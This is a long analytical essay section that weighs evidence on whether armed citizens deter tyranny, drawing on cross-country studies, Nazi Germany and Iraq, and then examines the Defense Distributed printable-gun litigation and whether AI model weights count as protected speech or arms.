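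More recent armed protesters have mostly been on the right. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes people who brought guns to the rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, the Michigan legislature and Black Lives Matter protests, often to dominate a place where others disagreed with them. Some of them accept the insurrectionist reading of the Second Amendment and think they are defending the republic. The people they face may feel about as intimidated as a Republican voter did in 1875 when a rifle club stood outside the polling place.

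The Trace (2021), a news site that covers guns, reported that some of the mob that attacked the US Capitol that January had brought firearms and that several of the better-known participants were active in gun-rights groups. Many in the mob seem to have believed they were resisting a tyrannical government. They were trying to stop Congress from confirming an election result, as the White League had tried to reverse one in New Orleans. Police and the National Guard cleared the building, and Congress finished the count before morning.

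## Guns and freedom across countries, with Nazi Germany and Iraq

If private guns restrain governments, people in heavily armed countries should on average be freer than people elsewhere. Researchers have tested this with data from dozens of countries instead of relying on a few episodes from American history. But countries with many guns also differ from others in ways that affect freedom.

### Gun ownership in 59 countries

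In their 2008 study, Kopel and colleagues took estimates of guns per person from the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva that favours stricter gun control. They compared these with Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties, Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, the Heritage Foundation's index of economic freedom, and a World Bank ranking of purchasing power. Then they sorted the 59 countries into four groups by gun ownership.

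| Gun ownership | Guns per 1,000 people | Freedom House (1 is freest, 7 least free) | Corruption (10 is cleanest) | Economic freedom (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 388 | 1.93 | 7.09 | 69.79 |
| Second quarter | 145 | 2.80 | 4.35 | 63.59 |
| Third quarter | 81 | 2.53 | 4.75 | 62.57 |
| Lowest quarter | 24 | 2.32 | 4.31 | 63.03 |

The most heavily armed quarter of countries did best on every measure. Among the other three, more guns made no consistent difference, and the least armed quarter had a better Freedom House score than the middle two. Freedom House counts scores up to 2.5 as "free", so the least armed quarter also averaged "free". Kopel and colleagues mistakenly call it "partly free", like the middle two, and the Cato Institute repeated the error in an article against new gun laws after the 2012 Newtown school shooting.

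The results also depend on the cutoffs between groups. When Kopel and colleagues divided the countries into fifths, the top group had 11 members and an excellent Freedom House average of 1.36. Ten had perfect scores, all of them rich Western democracies except Uruguay, and the eleventh was Yemen. Saudi Arabia, one of the least free countries in the study, missed the group by one place. Including it would have worsened the average to 1.79.

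Kopel and colleagues then estimated how much each rating changed, on average, as gun ownership rose. An increase of one gun per person was associated with a gain of 4.4 points on the corruption index, 18.4 points on the economic freedom index and about 82 places in the purchasing-power ranking. France had 21 more guns per 100 people than Spain, so the estimates imply it should have scored about 0.9 points better on corruption and 3.9 points better on economic freedom. It scored 0.6 points better on corruption but 4.8 points worse on economic freedom.

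All three results were statistically significant at the usual level, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in twenty. Without the United States, the purchasing-power result was no longer significant, and the economic freedom result was significant only at a looser threshold. Kopel and colleagues object to excluding the United States because any effect of guns should be clearest in the country with the most guns. But they report no significant relationship between guns and the Freedom House scores, which are their closest measure of tyranny.

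The gun figures are also rough. Researchers estimate ownership mostly from registration records, which miss illegal guns, and from surveys, in which owners often lie. Serbians' answers to a United Nations survey implied that the country had 750,000 guns, although Serbians had registered more than a million and the best estimate was two million. The Cato Institute adds that countries with usable gun figures are probably freer than those without.

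### Which causes which

Kopel and colleagues describe several ways freedom could increase gun ownership. Prosperous people can afford more guns, and by their figures American ownership rose from 0.36 guns per person in 1948 to 0.93 in 2004. Honest officials also make it easier to get a licence, which may explain why Germany ranked 11th of the 59 countries in gun ownership despite its strict gun laws.

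In the other direction, they suggest that hunting, target shooting and being ready to defend a family give people confidence and a sense of responsibility, and that these habits support clean government. They concede that guns can also destroy freedom, as in the Congo, where warlords have used them to terrorise civilians. Better government can also reduce the number of guns. Mali persuaded Tuareg groups to hand over weapons by promising them fair treatment, although the Tuareg began to rearm when the government broke its promises.

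Kopel and colleagues say in the body of the article that the correlations do not establish cause and effect. But in the published abstract, they describe responsible gun culture as both a cause and a consequence of prosperity, economic freedom and low corruption. They were more cautious in the working paper's abstract, where they said the relationship existed only for countries with high gun ownership.

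Later research gives some support to both directions. In *Rule of Law and Gun Ownership*, Lee found that good courts and police raise gun ownership by making people richer, so that they have more to protect, and lower it by making them safer. Guns and good government could therefore go together even if officials never feared gun owners. In *Democracy at Gunpoint*, Middlewood, Finnell and Vegter (2024) compared American gun owners with other Americans in two large opinion surveys. Owners supported some democratic norms more strongly, but gun ownership showed no relationship with support for others. This is at best mild support for the idea of a beneficial gun culture, since the surveys measured people's beliefs, not what they would do under a tyrant.

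### Controlling for democracy and income

In *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification*, a pair of blog posts from August 2012, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky tested the argument on more than 150 countries. He was answering his friend Matt Glassman, who thought critics were wrong to joke about fighting tanks with handguns. Glassman argued that a tyrant can't put tanks on every street and relies on thugs with knives, clubs and small arms. He had watched videos from Iran of such men beating someone outside the victim's home, and thought they would not dare do this where as many households had guns as in the United States.

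Pepinsky compared the Small Arms Survey's 2007 gun ownership figures with two scores for state terror, one based on Amnesty International's reports and the other on the US State Department's. Both scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the best. He also used Freedom House's civil liberties ratings, scaled so that higher numbers mean more freedom. The table gives his estimates of how gun ownership relates to each measure, first alone and then after controlling for democracy and income per person.

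| Measure of freedom | Guns alone | Guns, controlling for democracy and income |
|---|---|---|
| State terror (Amnesty) | 0.166 | −0.053 |
| State terror (State Department) | 0.250 | −0.051 |
| Civil liberties (Freedom House) | 0.431 | 0.044 |

Pepinsky used the logarithm of gun ownership, so 0.166 means that a country with twice as many guns per person scored about 0.12 points better on the Amnesty scale. All three figures in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the last column are, and two of those have the opposite sign.

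Controlling for a variable means comparing countries that are alike in that respect. Imagine ten rich democracies that all score 4.5 for freedom from terror, and ten poor dictatorships that all score 2.5. Eight of the democracies and two of the dictatorships have many guns. The ten heavily armed countries average 4.1 and the ten lightly armed ones 2.9, so guns seem to raise the score by 1.2 points. But among the democracies, and among the dictatorships, heavily and lightly armed countries score the same. A regression makes this kind of comparison for several variables at once.

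Glassman replied that gun ownership might help keep a country democratic. The same twenty imaginary countries fit his explanation equally well. Suppose eight of the ten armed countries are democracies because their citizens have guns, while only two of the unarmed ones are democracies. Guns would then account for the entire 1.2-point gap, and controlling for democracy would hide their effect. Social scientists call this post-treatment bias, and Pepinsky accepted that he could not rule it out.

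In his second post, Pepinsky listed other reasons not to read his results as cause and effect. Governments that terrorise people may also restrict guns, so repression could be the cause of low gun ownership rather than the result. Some third factor, such as culture, could affect both. Gun counts are probably least accurate in poor dictatorships. The United States, with 88.8 guns per 100 people, was so far above every other country that the data cannot show what would happen if Americans owned 50 per 100.

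He still thought the figures should make people less confident that guns protect Americans from tyranny, because many countries with far fewer guns are at least as free. That seems right. Glassman's explanation is possible, but it needs evidence that democracies with armed citizens survive when similar ones without them fail.

In 2018, the left-wing American news site ThinkProgress compared gun ownership with changes in Freedom House scores since 2008 and found no significant correlation. Fiji and Ethiopia began with the same score and almost equally few guns, but by 2018 Fiji was much freer and Ethiopia was less free. Tunisia, which had the fewest guns per person in the world, improved the most. The comparison was simple, came from a partisan outlet, and covered only ten years. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and has ruled largely unchecked since, so a later end date would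 have made the country look much worse.

### The ruler's weapons

The most thorough peer-reviewed work on weapons and democracy is about governments' weapons rather than citizens'. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies through every independent country from 1820 to 2010. They found that modern weapons reached poor autocracies faster than economic development did, and that this held back democracy.

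According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), the best-armed autocracies are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in a given year than the worst-armed. If one autocracy had a 3.3 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year and another had a 2 percent chance, their chances over 30 years would be about 63 and 45 percent.

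A soldier facing a crowd in the early nineteenth century could fire two or three shots a minute and could not expect to hit anyone more than 75 metres away. Syria's government sent combat helicopters against protesters in the Arab Spring. Hariri and Wingender did not count civilian guns, so their study can't establish whether armed citizens would have offset the government's advantage in weapons. But it suggests that comparing the number of citizens with the number of soldiers, as Madison did, is a poor way to predict who would win today.

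### Armed and unarmed uprisings

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan asked whether people who rise against a government do better with weapons or without them. In *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the first chapter of their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they compare 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to achieve full or partial success.

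The Philippines had both armed and unarmed campaigns against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. Communist guerrillas fought him for years and never came close to taking power. In 1986, after Marcos claimed victory in a disputed election, his opponents organised strikes, boycotts and a rally of two million people. Part of the army changed sides, civilians surrounded its barracks to protect the soldiers, and Marcos fled to Hawaii.

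Chenoweth and Stephan think the number of participants explains most of the difference. Far more people will join a strike than a guerrilla army, including old people, parents and anyone unwilling to kill. A large and varied movement can put more pressure on the government, and soldiers are more likely to refuse orders when the protesters are unarmed. Secession was an exception to the general pattern. None of the nonviolent campaigns for it succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did.

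Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extends the count to 2019 and reports that, of the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, about 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded outright. Success rates since 2010 have been lower, at under 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 8 percent for violent ones.

Chenoweth considers several reasons for the decline, including governments that have learned to infiltrate protest movements and provoke them into violence. But she attributes more of it to the movements themselves, which have become smaller and rely too heavily on street demonstrations. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak. After 2010, that fell to 1.3 percent.

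Unarmed campaigns also appear less deadly. *Peace Science Digest* reports that between 1955 and 2013, governments carried out mass killings against 68 percent of violent campaigns and 23 percent of nonviolent ones. Some of that gap may exist because people take up arms against governments already massacring them.

Critics mostly object to the label "nonviolent". Chenoweth and Stephan admit that it simplifies a mixture of methods, since many movements have a violent fringe or an armed wing, as the African National Congress did in South Africa. A movement can also take up arms later, as in Syria after 2011 and Myanmar after 2021. In "Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails" (2018), the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley noted that protesters in many supposedly nonviolent uprisings threw stones, rioted or burned police stations, as Egyptians did in 2011. They found that riots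 were associated with political liberalisation in non-democracies. Alexei Anisin (2020) reclassified the campaigns with a separate category for unarmed violence and disputed the advantage of strictly peaceful protest.

These critics have a good case that successful movements were more violent than the word "nonviolent" implies. But the violence they describe involved stones, fire and fists, so it provides little support for private guns. In a 2015 article, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied armed groups operating alongside peaceful campaigns and found no overall benefit, and some signs that the armed groups reduced participation.

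Ukraine's revolution of February 2014 is harder to classify. Chenoweth treats it as a victory for people power, and a specialist interviewed by ThinkProgress doubted that guns played a significant role. But Andrew Higgins and Andrew Kramer of the *New York Times* reported that the police abandoned Kyiv partly because they feared protesters were bringing guns from the western city of Lviv. If so, the guns mattered even though few people fired them. The guns came from government armouries, as did many of the veterans' rifles in Athens, Tennessee, so private gun ownership contributed little.

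Chenoweth and Stephan's study of campaigns gives strong evidence that guns are usually a poor way to remove a tyrant, but it cannot settle whether guns deter tyranny. One of its main sources for violent campaigns includes only conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths, so the data would not include cases where deterrence worked.

### Nazi Germany

Kopel's more recent argument centers on deterrence. *Guns Kill People, and Tyrants with Gun Monopolies Kill the Most* (Kopel 2023) compares up to 750,000 excess gun homicides in the United States with 87 million excess killings of civilians in twentieth-century Europe. If private guns had prevented one percent of the European killings, they would have saved more people than the American homicides killed. But this comparison assumes that Americans face a similar risk of mass murder by a government, and that guns would have reduced the European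 killing instead of starting more wars.

Gun-rights writers cite Nazi Germany more often than any other case. Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer, makes the fullest version of the argument in "Nazi Firearms Law and the Disarming of the German Jews" (2000) and *Gun Control in the Third Reich* (2013). The law professor Bernard Harcourt responded to him in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2004. The two agree on most of what the German gun laws said.

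After losing the First World War, Germany ordered civilians to surrender their guns. A 1928 law let people buy firearms with a permit if the police considered them reliable. In March 1938 the Nazis loosened the rules again. Germans no longer needed a permit to buy rifles and shotguns, the minimum age fell from 20 to 18, and many officials and Nazi party members no longer needed a permit for handguns. The same law barred Jews from the firearms business. On 11 November 1938, a day after the anti-Jewish attacks known as Kristallnacht, a separate regulation prohibited Jews from owning any weapons.

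Harcourt concludes that the Nazis were, if anything, more favourable to guns than the democratic government before them, as long as the owners were people they trusted. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the disarming of the Jews as an example of ordinary gun control, because it was part of a campaign to persecute and then exterminate them.

Halbrook focuses more on how the police used laws that democratic politicians had written. From 1931 the German states could require owners to register their guns, and the interior minister warned that the lists must not fall into the hands of extremists. The Nazis took power in 1933. Alfred Flatow, a Jewish gymnast who had won gold medals for Germany at the 1896 Olympics, had registered his handguns in 1932. The police used the record to disarm and arrest him in October 1938. He died in the Theresienstadt ghetto in 1942.

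Harcourt is right that Hitler did not disarm the German public, so slogans claiming he did are false. But Halbrook is also right that permits and registers made it easier for the regime to find the people it did want to disarm. His evidence is a serious reason not to give a government a list of gun owners, but he also needs to show that the owners could have done much with their guns.

Jews made up less than one percent of Germany's population in 1933. In the weeks before Kristallnacht, the Berlin police announced that they had taken 1,702 firearms from the city's Jews, who still numbered roughly 100,000. More guns might have let some families drive off a mob, as Hartman Turnbow did in Mississippi, but Turnbow could appeal to the federal government afterwards, while in Germany the government had sent the mob. The regime also exploited armed resistance. Its excuse for Kristallnacht was that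 Herschel Grynszpan, a 17-year-old Jewish refugee, had shot a German diplomat in Paris.

In the Warsaw ghetto uprising of April 1943, about 700 Jewish fighters with pistols, homemade bombs and a few rifles attacked the troops who had come to deport the ghetto's last inhabitants. They held out for almost a month, until the Germans burned the ghetto building by building and killed or deported nearly everyone in it. The Bielski brothers' armed group did better in the forests of what is now Belarus, keeping about 1,200 Jews alive until the Soviet army arrived. Even a small chance of survival mattered greatly to people who would otherwise have been murdered, but neither group stopped the killing elsewhere.

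The deterrence argument also has to account for the other 99 percent of Germans. Most of them could buy a rifle without a permit after March 1938, yet they formed no armed movement against Hitler. The two most serious attempts on his life were by Georg Elser, a carpenter who built his own bomb, and by army officers. Armed private groups had mainly helped the Nazis. When Hitler took office in January 1933, the party had about 400,000 storm troopers, four times the number of soldiers the peace treaty allowed the army. Within weeks his government made thousands of them auxiliary police.

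### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

The evidence that Iraqis were heavily armed under dictatorship is weaker than opponents of the armed-citizenry argument suggest. They often cite Iraq as a country where a heavily armed population lived for decades under one of the world's worst dictators.

Kopel and colleagues list Iraq with 0.39 guns per person, more than Norway, and a Freedom House rating of "not free". They left Iraq out of their 59 countries because it lacked economic ratings. They give no year for the gun figure, and the freedom rating is for 2006, three years after the American invasion removed Saddam. His army collapsed in 2003, and looters carried off huge numbers of military weapons. If the gun figure also dates from after the invasion, it can't establish how many guns Iraqis had before it.

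In March 2003, shortly before the invasion, Neil MacFarquhar of the *New York Times* reported from Baghdad that most Iraqi households owned at least one gun. This is the best-known evidence from Saddam's time. It is plausible, since Baghdad had busy gun shops and many rural families had long kept rifles, but nobody could have carried out a reliable survey in a police state. Guns were also spread unevenly between supporters and opponents, because the regime armed party members and friendly tribes, so some private weapons were there to protect Saddam.

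The uprisings of March 1991 are much better documented. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, retreating soldiers began a revolt in Basra that spread across the Shia south, while Kurdish fighters rose in the north. The rebels soon held most of the country's 18 provinces. They had rifles and grenade launchers, many of them from deserters and captured army stores. Saddam's best troops had survived the war, and they retook the cities with tanks, artillery and helicopters. *Endless Torment* (1992), a Human Rights Watch report, describes mass executions. Estimates of the death toll run into the tens of thousands.

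Having guns did not save the Iraqi rebels in 1991, and fear of another revolt did not make Saddam govern more gently. Defenders of armed citizenship can fairly reply that the rebels came close and might have won if the American-led coalition had grounded Saddam's helicopters, but in that case the outcome would have depended on a foreign air force.

The Kurds did get foreign help. They had kept armed forces in the mountains for decades, but the Iraqi army still killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988, some with poison gas. In April 1991 the United States, Britain and France began keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the north and sent troops so that refugees could return. Saddam withdrew his forces that autumn, and the Kurds elected their own parliament in 1992. Kurdish fighters were essential for holding the territory, but they had not been able to protect it from air attack. In 1994 the main Kurdish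 parties began fighting each other, and in 1996 one of them invited Saddam's army back to help it capture the regional capital.

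## Printable gun files and the legal status of code, guns and weights

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small Texas company, posted files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. The files could spread as easily as PGP had, and the product was a gun, so the case combines both precedents that defenders of open weights cite. The company has been in court over the files since 2015, arguing that computer code is speech. The rulings are probably the best guide to how courts would treat model weights.

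### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

The argument comes from the crypto wars. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an export licence, and he eventually sued. On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*.

The majority relied on the difference between source code, which people can read, and object code, the machine language that a computer runs. Cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work, so the judges treated it as expression. The judges gave no opinion on object code because they had no evidence that anyone used it to express anything. They also objected to the licensing system because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason. This made it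 a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow.

Judge Bright sided with Bernstein but had doubts. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* quotes his short opinion, in which he accepted that encryption code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role. Judge Nelson, who dissented, called the code a building tool.

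Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug granted the request and withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The White House had announced two weeks earlier that it would lift most of the export controls, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but it is not binding precedent.

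Peter Junger's case left a more durable precedent. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, points out that the Sixth Circuit went further than the Bernstein majority by asking only whether people could use source code to express ideas, not whether anyone was doing so.

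The Junger court told the lower court to review the export rules under intermediate scrutiny, and did not strike them down itself. Under that test, the government must show that a rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

A government can pass that test. In 2001 the Second Circuit heard the case of Eric Corley, a magazine publisher who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, in both source and object code, because other programmers could learn from it. They still upheld the ban, reasoning that the law applied to the program only because it could make a computer decrypt a film, and that this ability was not speech.

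### The takedown of 2013

Cody Wilson, the law student who founded Defense Distributed, named his pistol the Liberator after a crude single-shot gun that the United States made in 1942 for resistance fighters in occupied countries. According to Forbes, people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered Wilson to remove them while it decided whether he had exported a weapon without a licence. He complied, but copies had already reached file-sharing sites.

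Wilson's company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the department in 2015 and asked to be allowed to publish during the case. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, by two to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that a delay would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files released in the meantime would stay online forever. The court therefore treated the impossibility of recalling a file as a reason to keep the restriction in place until the case was over, and a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to weights. Defenders of open weights usually draw the opposite conclusion, that restrictions aren't worth imposing because files can't be recalled.

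Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, but the Trump administration settled in 2018. According to the Second Amendment Foundation's *Defense Distributed v. Platkin*, Defense Distributed then published its files under a State Department licence. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission after a few days.

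Control over most of these files later passed to the Commerce Department, which still requires a licence before anyone posts a ready-to-print gun file openly on the internet. Since 2020 Defense Distributed has avoided this requirement by checking who its customers are, refusing anyone outside the United States, and sending the files over encrypted connections.

### New Jersey's ban

New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company with legal action in July 2018. It took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives until November, when the state made mailing them a crime too. The law prohibits giving an unlicensed person in the state, by any means, digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The offence carries five to ten years in prison.

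The company's challenge then stalled in a dispute over where to hear it. A Texas judge transferred the case to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit ruled that he should not have, and the New Jersey court refused three times to send it back. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026), who represent the company, call the standoff unprecedented. The choice of court also mattered for the outcome, since judges in different circuits follow different precedents on code.

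In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company on the speech claim. The judges, appointed by Reagan, Clinton and Obama, were unanimous. Krause, who wrote the opinion, agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but rejected the idea that it covers all code automatically. She used an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the concept of doing so, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. She also rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a score has no purely practical use, while a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She thought a closer comparison was an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a product, like a compass.

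Under the Third Circuit's approach, a judge considers the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. If an engineer shows a class the source code for a gun part to explain how the design spreads stress, she is using it to communicate with people who can understand it. If she sends a finished file to a stranger who prints it without looking at it, her claim to be communicating an idea is much weaker, even if the design is identical.

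Krause did not decide which description fits Defense Distributed. The company had listed a mixture of file types, including some that New Jersey's ban doesn't cover, such as plain text files about gun laws. It had asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but it did not explain what the printing files contained or how people used them, and it declined the lower court's invitation to add these details. Its lawyers say the files cannot run by themselves and are "mere information stores", much like blueprints.

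Advocates on both sides have made the ruling sound broader than it was. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by the gun-control group Everytown Law, presents it as confirming that the Constitution permits such laws. Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026) presents it as a special rule for guns. But Krause's test applies to all code, and a better-prepared plaintiff might pass it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling slightly improves technology companies' chances of claiming protection.

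Blackman and Flores describe the Third Circuit's disagreement with the Sixth Circuit as one about when to consider the code's function. In Junger, the Sixth Circuit accepted that code was speech, then considered its function when deciding whether the government had justified its rule. The Third Circuit considers function first, so a publisher who can't show that people use the code expressively loses before the government has to justify anything. This difference is important for anyone who publishes code, but it affects the final result less than the company's lawyers imply, since Corley also got past the first stage and still lost.

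Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida called it persuasive and denied temporary protection to CTRLPew, another publisher of gun files. California has meanwhile taken legal action against people in other states for hosting such files.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and the company appealed to the Supreme Court in August. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court told it to. Edwards (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that a single justice can make such a request, so it is weak evidence of how the Court will vote. New Jersey filed its response on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December, the justices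 had not announced whether they would take the case.

### Printed guns in Myanmar

The Liberator fired one shot at a time and was a poor weapon. A more important design, the FGC-9, appeared in 2020. Its German creator, who called himself JStark1809, intended this semi-automatic carbine for people who could not legally buy a gun. He worked with an anonymous online network instead of a company, so there was no company office for governments to contact. He died in 2021, shortly after a police raid, but the design stayed online.

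Myanmar is the best-documented case of people using printed guns against a dictatorship. The army seized power on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters over the next few months. Many young opponents of the coup decided to fight but had almost no weapons, and some villagers used hunting muskets. By the end of the year, photographs showed resistance fighters carrying printed guns called FGC-9s.

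By most accounts the printed guns were a stopgap. They jammed and were useful only at short range. Fighters used them in ambushes, for training and on guard duty, and switched to military rifles when they could get them. Nobody knows how many the resistance made. They probably mattered most in the first year, when a group with one working gun could use it to take better ones from a police post. The Americans had intended their 1942 Liberator pistol for the same purpose.

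Most of the resistance's firepower came from other sources. Ethnic armies such as those of the Karen and the Kachin, which had fought the central government for decades, trained the newcomers and shared weapons with them. Fighters also captured rifles from army posts and bought others on the black market. In October 2023 three ethnic armies began an offensive that took much of northern Shan State. They had artillery and dropped bombs from commercial drones. The government kept control of the air and bombed the towns it lost. In 2025 it recovered some of them, including Lashio, which one of the rebel armies handed back under pressure from China.

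Myanmar is fairly strong evidence that gun files spread despite efforts to stop them. A design by a man in Germany reached people with no legal source of guns, and neither American export rules nor the Burmese army prevented it. Myanmar is much weaker evidence that printed guns protect people from their government, because they were only a small part of an armed movement that has not removed the government. The American lawsuits also made little difference to the fighters, because Defense Distributed would have refused them its lawful service as foreigners.

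### Criminal use

The FGC-9 has appealed to people with very different politics. In 2025 an English jury convicted three neo-Nazis of planning a terrorist attack, and one of them had printed most of the parts for an FGC-9. On Yom Kippur in 2019, a gunman in Halle, Germany, tried to enter a synagogue and then killed two people nearby. He had made several of his weapons, some with printed parts, and wanted to prove that homemade guns worked. His guns jammed repeatedly, which probably saved lives.

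Criminals in the United States have less reason to print a whole gun because ordinary guns are easy to get. After someone shot the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024, police said they had found a partly printed pistol on the man they arrested. Small devices that turn an ordinary pistol into a machine gun are a more common problem. The federal firearms agency recovered 814 of them between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 between 2017 and 2021. Some were printed and others came from foreign sellers, so the increase can't be attributed to the files alone.

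These cases also show that printable gun files make the most difference in countries where guns are hard to get, and that they help a British terrorist as much as a Burmese rebel.

### Whether weights are speech

No American appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally does not. He writes that humans use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the federal government, argues instead that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

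The Third Circuit's questions support Rozenshtein's position. Nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code, and most people who download them want the model to perform a task. But a developer could make a better case than Defense Distributed did. Researchers examine published weights to learn how models work, alter them to test their theories, and repeat one another's experiments. This resembles the use of source code that persuaded the majority in Bernstein's case. The developer could also cite the Second Circuit, which was willing to treat object code as speech and didn't require code to be easy for humans to read.

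Success at that stage might not be enough. If Congress banned the release of models that can help someone build a biological weapon, the government would say, as it did in Corley's case, that it was restricting what the file can do. It would probably find it harder to defend a ban on models that criticise the president.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's output because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. Salib disagrees because he thinks AI output has no protected speaker behind it. He would still give it weaker protection, the kind courts apply to rules on listening or on loudspeakers.

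Both arguments concern a model's output, and neither settles whether people may distribute its weights. Barthold's point about readers is more useful for open weights because it doesn't depend on a company having anything to express. A reader's right to receive information would mean little if the government could remove every model that provided it. But a government that leaves dozens of models available can argue that restricting one model has not cut anyone off from ideas.

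Dean Ball thinks the slogan "code is speech" is too weak for this dispute, and wants to "move beyond" it by stressing that these are language models. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes him calling for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. The record of code cases suggests he is right about the slogan, though courts may also be more cautious about a technology that the government calls a threat to national security.

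*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any system for licensing weights, without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. Courts also expect a licensing law to contain clear standards, so that officials can't refuse people they dislike. The majority in Bernstein's case had objected to the lack of such limits.

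If these rules applied to weights, a developer would submit a model, officials would test it for dangers listed in the law, and they would have to either approve it by a fixed date or persuade a judge to block it. The deadline would matter even more than it did for films, because models become outdated so quickly that a year's delay could make one obsolete even if officials never refused it. Bernstein waited seven years from his first request to his appeal ruling.

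Such safeguards would address the fear of tyranny better than a right to publish everything, as long as courts remain independent. They would let a government stop a model's publication for a reason it could prove, but make it harder to do so for political reasons. They would also leave research papers alone. A paper explaining how to train a model is clearly speech, whatever courts decide about weights.

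### Whether weights are arms

The Second Amendment has limits, though it might seem to offer stronger protection because it covers dangerous things by design. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. But Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this was "not a right to keep and carry any weapon whatsoever". He accepted bans on gun ownership by felons, on guns in places such as schools, and on "dangerous and unusual" weapons, as well as conditions on commercial sales. The amendment protects only weapons in common use for lawful purposes.

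Scalia recognised that the founders valued the militia partly because it could resist tyranny. He conceded that an effective modern militia might need weapons that few people own, and that small arms in any number might be useless against bombers and tanks, but he did not think this changed the right. *Heller* therefore protects the weapons best suited to stopping a burglar but lets legislatures ban many of those best suited to fighting an army. On this point, the Court's leading opinion counts against using the Second Amendment as a precedent for spreading powerful AI.

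The word "arms" creates a further difficulty. *Heller* relies on eighteenth-century dictionaries that define arms as weapons or armour that a person wears or takes into his hands. But The Western Journal's *Supreme Court Demands Answers from NYC over Stun Gun Ban* (2026) notes that in 2016 the Court rejected a Massachusetts ruling that had upheld a ban on stun guns, and repeated that "bearable arms" include weapons that did not exist in 1791. A person can still hold a stun gun and use it on an attacker, while a general-purpose model that writes letters and software is much further from the definition.

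Weaver (2022), in *Everything Is Not Terminator AI and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*, expects military systems that contain AI to reach consumers as home security devices that identify threats before using force, or as drones that guard a person outdoors. Such a device could well be an arm, but that would not make every model an arm just because some weapons contain one.

Some recent rulings on gun parts suggest a narrower way to bring software under the Second Amendment. In September 2026 Judge Maryellen Noreika ruled against Delaware's ban on unfinished frames and receivers, the central parts of a gun. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed 'Ghost Gun'*, she reasoned that these parts are arms because a gun needs them to work. By the same logic, software that aims or controls a protected weapon might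 also count as arms. Delaware has asked her to reconsider, and it denies that the Second Amendment protects making guns at all.

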